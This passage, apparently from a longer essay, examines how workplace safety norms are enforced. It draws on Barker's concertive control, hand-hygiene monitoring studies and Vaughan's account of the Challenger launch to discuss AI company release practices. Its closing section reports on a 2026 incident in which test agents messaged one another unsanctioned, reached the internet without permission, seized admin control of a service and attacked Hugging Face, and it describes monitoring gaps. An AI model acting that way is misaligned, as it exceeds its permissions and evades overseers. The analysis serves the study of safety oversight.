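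Then the company hired people who had not taken part in those conversations. The original members turned their agreements into rules for the newcomers, on matters such as punctuality, and over time the teams wrote rules down and enforced them. The old supervisors might have tolerated someone arriving a few minutes late, but the teams would not. One worker told Barker that he used to be able to chat when the boss was away, but now the whole team was around him and watching. Barker called this concertive control, meaning control that workers exercise together over one another, and some workers found it a strain. He argued that it bound them more tightly than the old hierarchy had, and was harder to resist because they had made it themselves.

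The study covers one factory, but it offers a possible answer to the problem of newcomers, which the moving-light experiments left open. The team enforced its standards before new members had come to take them for granted, so newcomers had a reason to comply from the first week. The formula suggests why a team can be stricter than a boss. If a supervisor has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a lapse and each of nine teammates independently has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one teammate notices is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 per cent.

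Barker's teams enforced delivery and attendance, the values they had settled on. Peer pressure does not inherently favour caution. It can hold engineers to a higher standard than any company policy does when their team prides itself on careful evaluation, but in a team that prides itself on shipping, the same questions and looks can wear down anyone who wants two more days for evaluation.

### Code review and launch meetings

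Code review is the most regular form of peer control for many software engineers. Before a change becomes part of the shared code, a colleague reads it, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. The comments usually stay on record with both names, so teammates can read them later. An engineer who writes code that stops a test after half its cases knows, as she writes it, that a colleague will read that line.

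Review also addresses colleagues' tendency to rely on one another to object. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled this with agents who could break a norm and could punish others for breaking it, at some loss to themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agents ended up constantly breaking the norm and punishing nobody. When Axelrod added a second norm of punishing those who failed to punish, the original norm held. The encyclopedia notes that the model leaves out the effort of watching for breaches, which might lead agents to stop watching once breaches become rare.

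Objecting is part of a code reviewer's job, so it is easier in a review than over lunch. The approval carries the reviewer's name, and if the change later causes trouble, colleagues can ask why she let it through. This resembles Axelrod's metanorm, under which people are punished for failing to enforce a norm. Reviewing still takes effort, however, and a reviewer with six changes waiting on a Friday may approve the last two after a glance.

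At a launch meeting, many people hear the lead's account at once, so a bad answer has worse consequences for the lead, who will probably rehearse the likely questions beforehand. Much of the meeting's effect on the lead's behaviour comes from this preparation. But those present usually see a summary that the lead or her team has prepared. A code reviewer can read the line that cuts the test short, while people at the meeting may see only a slide with a green mark beside "safety evaluation". It is also harder to object in front of fifteen people who want to launch than in a written comment to one author.

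### Where colleagues' control fails

Colleagues' expectations most obviously fail to constrain engineers when no one sees what they do, but engineers can also hide a shortcut when colleagues see the result and not how it was reached. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), described in the Stanford encyclopedia, one participant divided $10 with another. The divider could split the money equally, keep $8 and give $2, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Dividers used the coin most when recipients could see whether they had used it. When recipients could see only the resulting split, the most common choice was to take the $8 directly, since recipients could not tell greed from an unlucky toss.

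The smaller test that finishes on Monday night offers the same cover, because colleagues cannot tell whether the engineer chose it for good reasons. An ambiguous standard also helps her. Xiao and Bicchieri (2010) set up a game in which returning a favour would have made the players' earnings less equal, so two principles of fairness, reciprocity and equality, conflicted. Most players who could return the favour kept the money. If "tested" can mean two things, the lead is likely to prefer the meaning that lets her launch.

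Colleagues also have to understand what they see. The 60 per cent chance of being noticed in the shared office applies only if everyone who looks at the test realises it is incomplete. If only one in three would realise, the chance falls to 20 per cent and the engineer's expected loss to one day, which is less than the two days she would save. A reviewer may check that an evaluation script runs correctly without knowing that its questions are too easy to reveal a dangerous capability. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update were experts. Review is harder when an AI agent wrote the code, because the reviewer may be the first person to try to understand it.

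Loyalty to the team can make colleagues' expectations push an engineer to break a norm. If the engineer's teammates have promised the launch to a customer and would resent a delay, she might be willing to give up two days of work to avoid their resentment. The shortcut would then be worth four days to her, so an expected loss of three would no longer deter her. Her teammates might notice the shortcut, fully understand it, and still protect her from other teams' questions. Norms that are bad for the group can last in this way. The encyclopedia cites experiments by Abbink and colleagues (2017) in which punishment by peers kept inefficient norms in place.

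News that others are breaking a norm weakens it in a different way, by undermining the empirical expectation that others will follow it. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) asked participants to divide money with someone who had no say in the split. Beforehand, some participants learned what most people in an earlier session had done, some learned what most had said one ought to do, and some learned both. The reported behaviour and opinions were sometimes generous and sometimes selfish. Both kinds of information influenced participants' choices when they agreed. When they conflicted, only the information about what people had done made a difference. This evidence suggests that an engineer who hears at an all-hands meeting that everyone believes in complete tests, and hears at lunch that two teams released early last month, will act on what she heard at lunch.

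Later studies that compare the two kinds of information directly have produced conflicting results, according to *Thinking of norms—or being told what they are*. *Dictator Game Giving* describes a study that supports Bicchieri and Xiao, in which adolescents ate more fruit after hearing how much their peers ate but not after hearing how much their peers thought they should eat. It also reports contrasting results from research on retirement saving.

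The traffic light experiment tested the effect of seeing others break a rule rather than reading about it. Some participants watched the circles of up to six earlier players while deciding whether to wait. With no other circles on the screen, 77 per cent waited, and seeing everyone obey raised this only slightly. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered the share who waited by about eight percentage points. When all six broke the rule, 55 per cent still waited. In a separate test, Gächter and colleagues found that watching others break the rule made breaking it seem less inappropriate but did not change opinions of following it.

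In a game run by Fehr and Fischbacher, two players could each cooperate or defect, and defecting always earned a player 10 extra points. Outsiders could then punish the players. When one player defected against a partner who had cooperated, 46 per cent of outsiders punished the defector, who lost about 10 points on average, enough to cancel the gain. When both defected, only 21 per cent punished, and each defector lost less than 2 points. If colleagues react as these outsiders did, the first lead to release a model on partial results may be punished, and a lead who does so after others have will be punished very little.

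## How to tell the two mechanisms apart

The two explanations of why an engineer waits for a late test imply different behaviour if her circumstances change, for instance if nobody can read her test log or if she hears that another lead has released on partial results.

### What each account predicts

Each account's predictions in the table follow from its assumptions. The two rival explanations, private conviction and formal sanctions, have their own columns.

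| Situation | Cognitive account | Policing account | Private conviction | Formal sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see what she does | No change | More shortcuts | No change | More shortcuts, unless the company could find out later |
| The company stops monitoring her | No change | Back to the earlier level, unless colleagues can still see | No change, unless monitoring had weakened the conviction | Back to the earlier level |
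| She learns that colleagues cheat | Surprise, then possibly more shortcuts, because she now has the option in mind | More shortcuts, because she expects less disapproval | Little change | More shortcuts if the cheats went unpunished |
| Someone proposes a shortcut and she refuses | A quick or puzzled refusal | Hesitation, longest when she is unsure who would notice | A quick refusal if the act seems plainly wrong | Hesitation while she weighs the penalty |
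| Someone asks why she waited | "That's how we do releases" | She mentions colleagues, more freely in private | She mentions harm to others, in public and in private | She mentions the rule or the penalty |
| She has just joined | She copies what she sees | She tries shortcuts until colleagues react | She behaves as she did in her last job | She complies once she knows the penalties |

Good conduct when nobody is watching is evidence against policing by colleagues and formal sanctions as explanations, but it does not establish that the unsafe option was unthinkable. Suppose a manager starts out thinking all four explanations equally likely. She guesses that an engineer would wait for every test in an unwatched year with probability 0.95 if the shortcut never occurs to the engineer, 0.90 if the engineer thinks it wrong, 0.40 if the engineer fears the company and 0.30 if the engineer fears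 colleagues. After a perfect year, the manager should put the probability that the shortcut never occurred to the engineer at about 37 per cent, and the probability that the engineer thought it wrong at about 35 per cent. The perfect year makes both fear explanations less likely, but it barely helps her distinguish between the other two.

Telling those two explanations apart requires drawing the engineer's attention to the shortcut, and news that colleagues cheat does this. An engineer who avoids the shortcut out of conviction already knew she could take it, and it is no less wrong because others do. An engineer who had never considered it now needs a reason to refuse, and may not have one.

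Telling policing by colleagues apart from formal sanctions depends on who can see an engineer's log. If other engineers can read it but managers cannot, disapproval is the main thing that could deter her from breaking a norm, though a colleague could still report her.

Hesitation is the weakest test in the table. Phillips and Cushman found that people in a hurry were more likely to call immoral acts impossible, so a quick refusal is consistent with both conviction and the cognitive account. An engineer who has had the same argument many times will also answer quickly. And timing her answer requires someone to propose the option first, which brings it to mind.

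### Hand-washing in hospitals

The best field evidence on how people behave when unwatched comes from hospitals. Staff know they should clean their hands before and after touching a patient, but they often don't. Auditors have traditionally stood on the ward and counted how often staff do. Dispensers that log every use now let researchers compare what staff do with and without an auditor in sight. The difference is an example of the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching.

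*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) logged every dispenser use in two units of a teaching hospital for eight months and tracked where the auditors went. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moment. The rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditor arrived, so a busy spell on the ward is unlikely to explain the difference. Inside patients' rooms, the rate did not change significantly.

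Secret observers found a similar gap. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 38 open observers and 93 secret ones, most of them medical students, at a large hospital in Taiwan. In 3,047 pairs of observations matched for department, occupation, place and time, open observers recorded 78 per cent compliance and secret observers 55 per cent. Nurses' compliance was 84 per cent under open observation and 54 per cent under secret observation, while physicians' was 68 and 57 per cent. An open audit would therefore rank nurses well ahead of physicians, although nurses were slightly behind when observed secretly. Most of the open observers were nurses, which may partly explain why nurses reacted so strongly.

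In *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020) reviewed nine studies and found estimates of the effect ranging from 4.2 to 65.3 per cent, with a median of 35.6. They judged the studies' methods poor. The lowest estimate came from intensive care, where staff may be more aware of the danger. Only two of the studies tracked how long the effect lasted, and in both it soon faded.

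In a small German study, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) placed a trained student in rooms of a 16-bed intensive care unit for ten morning sessions, in full view of the staff. The student recorded 70 per cent compliance, but Rahe and colleagues estimated from dispenser logs that the true unwatched rate was about 53 per cent. Dispenser use returned to its old level as soon as a session ended. In earlier years, a hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had recorded 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit, so it seems to matter who is watching. The hospital had trained and reminded its staff for years, so ignorance cannot explain the gap.

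One detail in the German study seems to fit the cognitive account better. Staff took nearly the same amount of disinfectant each time on observed days (2.91 millilitres) as on other days (2.81). They seem to have pressed the lever two or three times without thinking about it. But the extra presses take about a second, so skimping would have saved them almost no time.

Colleagues' expectations can also undermine an audit. An infection specialist interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described a nurse who saw the auditors, got up and warned the others in an intensive care room to wash their hands. The nurse was enforcing the norm only while the auditors were there.

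### What happened when monitoring ended

The largest study of monitoring followed staff for much longer. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) used data from a company whose radio badges record whether each caregiver uses a dispenser when they should. The data covered more than 20 million occasions for hand-washing in 71 units across 42 hospitals over three and a half years. Because units switched the system on at different times, Staats and colleagues could separate its effect from general trends, such as a public campaign that reached every hospital at once.

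UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose from 28.4 times a day per bed to 46 when badge monitoring launched, while use by staff without badges did not change. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then slowly declined. Units that had complied more before monitoring also gained more from it. The policing formula (p × s > g) offers one explanation. The badge raises the chance of being noticed, which matters more where colleagues care more about what they notice. Better managers in those units may also explain the larger gains.

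Some units later stopped using the badges but kept counting dispenser use. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports 12 such units at nine hospitals, while the researchers' own conference summary reports nine units. After monitoring ended, compliance in these units fell below its original level. RFID Journal gives about 46 per cent before monitoring and 44 per cent after. UCLA Anderson Review reports a larger fall in dispenser use, from 35 to 28.4 times a day per bed.

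On the cognitive account, a year or more of daily repetition should have made hand-washing routine, but it evidently did not. One possible reason is Zucker's argument that sanctions make a practice seem less like a plain fact. Formal sanctions and the simple policing formula would both explain a return to the old level, but not a fall below it.

In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggests "crowding out": fear of penalties had replaced the staff's own motives, so they had no motive left once the fear was gone. Staff may also have concluded that management no longer cared, as RFID Journal notes, or they may have seen colleagues washing less and lowered their expectations of one another. Dai says the team has no data on the underlying psychology. Hospitals also didn't drop the badges at random.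 They typically did so when budgets ran out, and a unit short of money may have had other problems.

### From nurses to engineers

None of these studies took place at an AI company, and hand-washing differs from a release decision. A nurse may have up to 100 occasions to wash in a 12-hour shift, each lasting seconds, and can seldom trace an infection to one she missed. A release lead makes a few large decisions a year, usually with time to think and other people in the room. The hospital results therefore apply best to engineers' small, frequent tasks, such as reading through logs, recording odd results and checking a colleague's code. A company should expect its open audits to overstate how well engineers do those tasks.

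The studies are also a poor test of the cognitive account, because staff who skip a practice about half the time don't take it for granted. UCLA Anderson Review describes an earlier study by the same team in which hand-washing on entering a room fell from 43 per cent at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35 per cent at the end. A norm that people followed without thinking should not weaken like that. Engineers may follow some routines, such as saving their code to the shared system, far more automatically, and watching them could have almost no effect on those routines.

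An engineer at a software company who stops a test early usually leaves a record, even if no one reads it for months, whereas nobody can later find out that a nurse skipped a hand wash in an empty corridor. The engineer may behave well because someone could check the record, so her good conduct when no one is watching is weaker evidence against policing than the nurse's.

### What safety surveys establish

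There is far more research on safety climate, workers' shared perception of how much safety counts where they work. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire and compare the scores with accidents or with how safely people work. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined studies from industries such as mining, manufacturing and health care. Safe behaviour was most strongly linked to workers' safety knowledge and motivation, closely followed by climate. Accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to the climate of the work group.

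Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found a modest correlation of −0.24 between a group's safety climate and its later injuries, so climate accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. The best single predictor was whether workers thought management was committed to safety (−0.30).

Past injuries predicted safety climate slightly better (−0.29) than climate predicted later injuries. People who have seen a colleague hurt may reasonably conclude that their employer doesn't take safety seriously, so accidents can lead to a poor safety climate as well as result from one. Beus and colleagues also found that many questionnaires included questions about things other than climate, such as how dangerous the job was, and that this inflated the link between past injuries and climate.

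Better questionnaires would still not identify the mechanism. In the model that Christian and colleagues tested, safety climate affects behaviour through knowledge and motivation, where motivation means how willing a person is to make an effort to be safe and how much they value doing so. An engineer could score high on motivation because she dreads her colleagues' contempt, fears dismissal, or believes that shortcuts are wrong. One who never thinks of shortcuts might give almost any answer. Most of the studies were also one-time surveys, and in many the same workers rated both the climate and their own behaviour.

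He, Wang and Payne (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, examined 38 possible factors behind a good safety climate across 136 studies. Interactions between people were the most strongly linked to it. This could fit either mechanism, because colleagues can police one another and also teach newcomers what to take for granted.

Experiments that change something can at least establish a cause. *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* combined 100 samples from studies of safety training. Training improved workers' knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations but their voluntary safety activity by only 0.25. The German nurses illustrate the gap between knowledge and behaviour, since they knew what to do and did it when the student was in the room.

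### Tracking what people find thinkable

Sociologists who study institutions have a similar problem on a larger scale. In *The Typical Tools for the Job*, Schneiberg and Clemens (2006) reviewed research on how nations and companies come to resemble one another. Researchers have found that countries' school policies are much more alike than one would expect from their economies, and that members of UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture body, are more likely to have policies in line with its constitution. Schneiberg and Clemens accept this as good evidence of outside influence, but they object when researchers treat that influence as proof that a shared culture has shaped what governments can imagine. A government may also adopt a policy because membership gives it access to money, or because it wants to look respectable.

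The same objection applies to AI companies. If several of them adopt the same test after an industry body recommends it, that is evidence of outside influence, but it doesn't show whether their engineers can no longer imagine releasing a model without the test or just don't want to have to explain why it was skipped.

Schneiberg and Clemens want researchers to study how people define and argue about alternatives, and how the range of "thinkable" ones varies over time and between places. They give an example from railway history. Frank Dobbin had argued that each country's political culture limited which solutions its policymakers could imagine. Gerald Berk, studying one American railway, found that people had thought of other ways to organise the industry, and that these remained plausible until court cases and regulators made them unworkable. Someone who looked only at the outcome could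 have mistaken a legal restriction for a limit on what people could imagine.

The most practical suggestion is to compare what people say in public with what they say in private. If a practice depends on enforced rules, people can be expected to conform in public but complain, joke and look for ways round it in private, so they can still imagine alternatives. If they have made the norm their own, they should express the same values in both places and be shocked by a breach. If they take the practice for granted, they should hardly discuss it and should find a breach hard to understand.

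That middle pattern fits private conviction better than policing. Engineers who comply only because colleagues might object should sound more like people under enforced rules, except that they would complain about a fussy reviewer instead of management.

The cognitive account is hard to confirm because the evidence for it is mostly that nobody discusses alternatives. Schneiberg and Clemens accept that a researcher would need to search a great deal of material before concluding that nobody had discussed one. In a company, even that might not be enough, because engineers who know that lawyers could one day read their messages may voice their doubts only in person. When a team does release on partial results, the questions that other engineers ask in the following week ("how did that happen?" or "how did they get away with it?") are better evidence than a year in which the subject never came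 up.

### What an AI company could measure

The two mechanisms are easier to tell apart in AI companies than in hospitals, because so much of AI companies' work is already recorded. Exception requests, in which an engineer formally asks to shorten or skip a check, would be a useful place to start. Each request shows that someone considered the option. A lack of requests shows little, since engineers may not think of asking, may be embarrassed to ask, or may take the shortcut without asking. If one team's request became widely known and a sudden run of requests from other teams followed, that would suggest those teams had not thought of it before, or had not thought it acceptable.

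Near-miss reports, which describe events that could have caused harm but did not, have a similar weakness. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. A rise in reports may mean more danger or more honesty. A company needs a second count that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report, as hospitals have in their dispensers. Automatic logs of tests that stopped early or of blocked attempts to reach outside a test environment could provide this count, and the share of those events that engineers also reported would be more useful than either figure alone.

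The most direct evidence on the consideration model would come from abandoned shortcuts. An engineer might write a line that halts a test after half its cases and delete it ten minutes later, and the version history may keep both steps. If a company's logs of 200 late tests contain 30 shortcuts, 24 abandoned and 6 carried out, then engineers considered a shortcut in at least 15 per cent of late tests and took it in 20 per cent of those cases, giving an unsafe rate of 3 per cent. If they also considered a shortcut in 30 other tests without typing anything, they considered one in 30 per cent of tests and took it in 10 per cent of those, and the unsafe rate is still 3 per cent. The timing of a deletion helps too. If an engineer deletes a shortcut after a reviewer's comment, that suggests her colleagues influenced her, but if she deletes it before anyone has seen it, the reason could be conviction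 or the expectation of a comment.

To learn why engineers give up shortcuts, a company would have to run an experiment, and it could copy the hospitals' staggered start. It could open the test logs of half its teams, chosen at random, to other engineers in January, and those of the remaining teams in April. For the three months in between, it could compare the two groups under the same deadlines. If shortcuts fell in the first group, that would favour the policing account. If they fell only when managers could read the logs, formal sanctions would be the better explanation. No change would fit either the cognitive account or private conviction, unless engineers had assumed all along that someone could look.

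Sample size is a serious obstacle. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), a company would need more than 1,100 late tests in each half to detect a fall in unsafe releases from 4 to 2 per cent. No company has that many major releases. Detecting a gap as large as the one in Taiwan, between 55 and 78 per cent, would take a little over 60 observations in each half, although repeated observations of the same engineers count for less than observations of different engineers. Such experiments are feasible for daily routines but not for the rare decisions that matter most.

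Closing the logs again could also leave teams more careless than they were at the start. In the hospitals that dropped their badges, staff ended up washing their hands less than they had before the badges. Secretly observing engineers is risky too. According to Purssell and colleagues, the World Health Organization advises against secret hand-washing audits because staff who discover them may become mistrustful. Telling engineers that someone will study the version history is fairer, but some will then try out their shortcuts elsewhere.

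## How risky practice comes to seem normal

The process that makes waiting for a test automatic can also make skipping one automatic, because Berger and Luckmann's steps don't require the repeated solution to be careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a careless solution being repeated at NASA, the US space agency. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to count as acceptable after being repeated without disaster. She studied the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

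### The damaged seals

The shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in sections, and rubber-like rings called O-rings sealed the joints between them. On Challenger the O-rings failed, and hot gas burned through the wall of a booster. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that O-rings sometimes came back damaged.

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she reconstructed the decisions about the space shuttle's boosters from 1977 to 1985. She used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Engineers repeatedly found a damaged O-ring after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They then analysed the damage and redefined it as an "acceptable risk", and the shuttle flew again.

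The first of these decisions set a numerical standard for how much damage the engineers would tolerate. When the next flight came back safely, the decision became a precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more erosion. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they tried to solve the problem by adding a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and since the shuttle kept returning, their fixes seemed to work.

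The warning signs were also hard to interpret at the time. When several undamaged flights followed a fix, the problem seemed to be over, and some damage seemed to come from a cause that was unlikely to recur. People had grown used to the damage by the time it became frequent.

The same thing could happen with late tests at an AI company. Suppose a release lead gets written permission to launch with 95 per cent of a test's cases complete, because the rest resemble cases the model has already passed. Nothing goes wrong. The next lead asks for 90 per cent and cites the earlier launch. If each lead asks for five points less than the last, the eighth will launch at 60 per cent, still with written permission. Each launch departs only slightly from the one before, and small departures last longer than large ones. In MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, the milder planted standard outlived the extreme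 one.

People at NASA stopped raising the careful option, which was to ground the shuttle until someone had redesigned the joint. The chief engineer of the booster project told Vaughan that a redesign needed a strong reason, because it would take time and money, and that a case for calling the shuttle unsafe to fly "really just was not on the table". A manager on the project recalled spending far more time each day on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

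### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in three locations joined a teleconference about the weather. The overnight forecast was 22°F (−5.5°C), according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager interviewed in Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy*, remembers hearing that the temperature might drop to 18°F and worrying that the O-rings would not work properly in such cold. Thiokol's engineers had only a few hours to put their evidence together.

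Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers challenged the data, which were thin. According to Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, faith in the O-rings' built-in redundancy turned a firm limit into the much weaker statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". Thiokol's managers then asked for a private break, overruled their engineers, and came back with a recommendation to launch, which McDonald refused to sign.

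Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued for a delay, later told investigators that his side had to prove that the launch was unsafe. NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* attributes this reversal to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. With so little data on cold weather, neither side could have proved its case, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

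The engineers' past work also weakened their case with NASA's managers. Vaughan found that the engineers who opposed the launch had for years accepted O-ring damage in the charts and risk assessments they produced for earlier flights.

### Mistake or misconduct

A presidential commission's report on the disaster implied that NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had knowingly taken a chance and broken internal rules to do so. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this kind of explanation the "amoral calculator" model. In this model, a firm breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, allowing for the chance that it can delay or avoid punishment. The reasoning is the same as in the policing formula (p × s > g), except that the law, rather than colleagues, imposes the penalty.

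Vaughan expected at first to confirm this model. Looking for an example of organisational misconduct, she picked the three most controversial rule violations in the commission's report. In the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules. After severe O-ring damage in 1985, for instance, managers had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it before every remaining flight. Commission members were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception once engineers had completed that review.

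Other evidence also meant something different to insiders. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the boosters' charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then found a document from before the first flight that required engineers to judge whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable. When Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, he was using an official category that covered more than 700 of the shuttle's parts. People at NASA who wanted to alarm one another said instead that something could lead to "a bad day".

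Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". Managers and engineers had agreed, flight after flight, that the risk was acceptable. She put this down partly to their shared training as engineers, who expect to compromise between cost, schedule and safety.

Feynman's objection still holds despite this evidence, because a safe return is not good evidence of safety even when the paperwork is correct. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch. If each flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent it would be about 79 per cent. The 24 earlier successes therefore did little to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 4 per cent risk, and they provided no evidence about launches in freezing weather. Vaughan replies that NASA's people also relied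 on engineering analysis, which explains their confidence but does not show that it was justified.

Defenders of the commission's reading can also point to the telephone conference. During the private break, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Someone who says that knows that an engineering judgement and a management judgement would differ. NASA's managers then failed to tell their superiors about the dispute. Vaughan attributes the superiors' lack of information to the organisation's structure, and notes that everyone knew about the recurring damage. But knowing that O-rings erode is different from knowing that the contractor's engineers had advised against launching the next morning.

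Until Vaughan's book appeared in 1996, the dominant explanation for the Challenger launch decision was groupthink, according to Astronomy. In groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis, members of a group put harmony first and censor their own doubts. This is closer to the policing account, because it assumes people had doubts and suppressed them, whereas Vaughan describes people who for years had little doubt. Her evidence for this is strong up to 1985, because engineers wrote the charts before they knew the outcome. It is weaker for the night before the launch, when the engineers said plainly what they feared. For that night she relies more on testimony from people who had reason to say they had thought the launch safe.

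NASA's waivers also suggest a problem with using exception requests to measure how often engineers consider a shortcut. Once reviewers approve every request, engineers may fill in the form with no more thought than they give any other routine task.

### Four mechanisms in AI companies

In September 2026, Emilio Barkett and three co-authors applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They identify four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and trace them through Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Their main warning is that a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens within those processes. NASA's waivers are an example of this drift.

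Production pressure is the easiest mechanism to find at AI companies. Barkett and colleagues point to competition between laboratories and rivalry between the United States and China, which put the burden of proof on whoever asks for more time. OpenAI executives put the burden there when they answered a warning about monitoring by citing release dates. But OpenAI has also decided to slow or hold back its Astra models, which shows that production pressure does not always determine what a company does.

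The second mechanism is false assurance from past success. When a model passes its evaluations and nothing bad happens after launch, the company takes this as confirmation that both the model and the evaluations were sound. This inference is weaker than it was at NASA, where engineers flew much the same vehicle each time, because a new AI model can do things the last one could not. A year without incidents for one model is little evidence that the next is safe.

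Structural secrecy means that the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. At NASA, engineers at the lowest level of the pre-launch review argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. Vaughan found that by the time the assessment reached the top level, it took up two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had disappeared. Outside safety inspectors rarely visited and heard about a problem only if NASA's own engineers had called it serious. At Three Mile Island, operators habitually handled small faults informally, so nobody collected or analysed them. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders at AI companies likewise work with different information, and that testers may record a problem without having the authority to change a release.

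The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI companies, which write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. "Erosion" doesn't quite fit AI companies, since they never had a strong independent regulator to lose, so the Boeing comparison works better as a warning about how oversight might develop than as a description of a decline.

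Barkett and colleagues admit that their argument is conceptual and that nobody has yet tested it on AI companies. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in failure, because a company with the same four problems and no accident would not have been included. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in all five industries it covered, from oil and gas to rail, but researchers who study normalised deviance tend to choose settings where they expect to find it.

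Barkett and colleagues also concede that the full evidence for normalisation exists only after a disaster. Until then, the resignations of safety researchers and the revisions to companies' safety policies could equally be signs of organisations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest looking at what prompts the revisions. Loosening a policy after competitors' launches suggests normalisation, while changing it after new safety findings suggests learning. People at AI companies also know far more about this kind of risk than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough, but accept that this is hard to verify.

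### What OpenAI's staff had seen by July 2026

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing a cybersecurity test. Two documents from the following month, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, describe what staff had assumed and noticed before the attack.

According to the technical report, OpenAI had restricted its test environments before the incident based on its "understanding of the threat at the time", balancing security against usefulness. Staff ran the tests without the safeguards that protect customers because they wanted to measure everything the models could do. Monitors that read a model's reasoning as it works already covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. That choice makes sense if one assumes that a model in a sealed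 environment needs less monitoring than one outside it. OpenAI later calculated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent, a model working through a task on its own, taking part in an exchange of messages that nobody had set up, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym and found its agents passing messages to one another, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July an internal service broke down under the agents' activity, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service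 offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had identified and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

This looks much like the sequence Vaughan found at NASA, where staff noticed an anomaly, analysed it, made a repair and carried on. The June advice fits her account best. In ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so signs of an attack that led back to it may have looked like the test working as intended.

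In other respects the incident is a poor match. It took about six weeks, which left little time for a precedent to become established, and OpenAI's staff did not share a settled belief that the behaviour was acceptable. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or did not grasp their significance, although an OpenAI team had seen some of them in May. That suggests structural secrecy more than normalisation. Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring, so those executives knew of the risk, and their decision is closer to the deliberate calculation that Vaughan ruled out in NASA's case.

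Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, when staff saw each one among many other alerts. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter document that they "should have".

### The argument over iterative deployment

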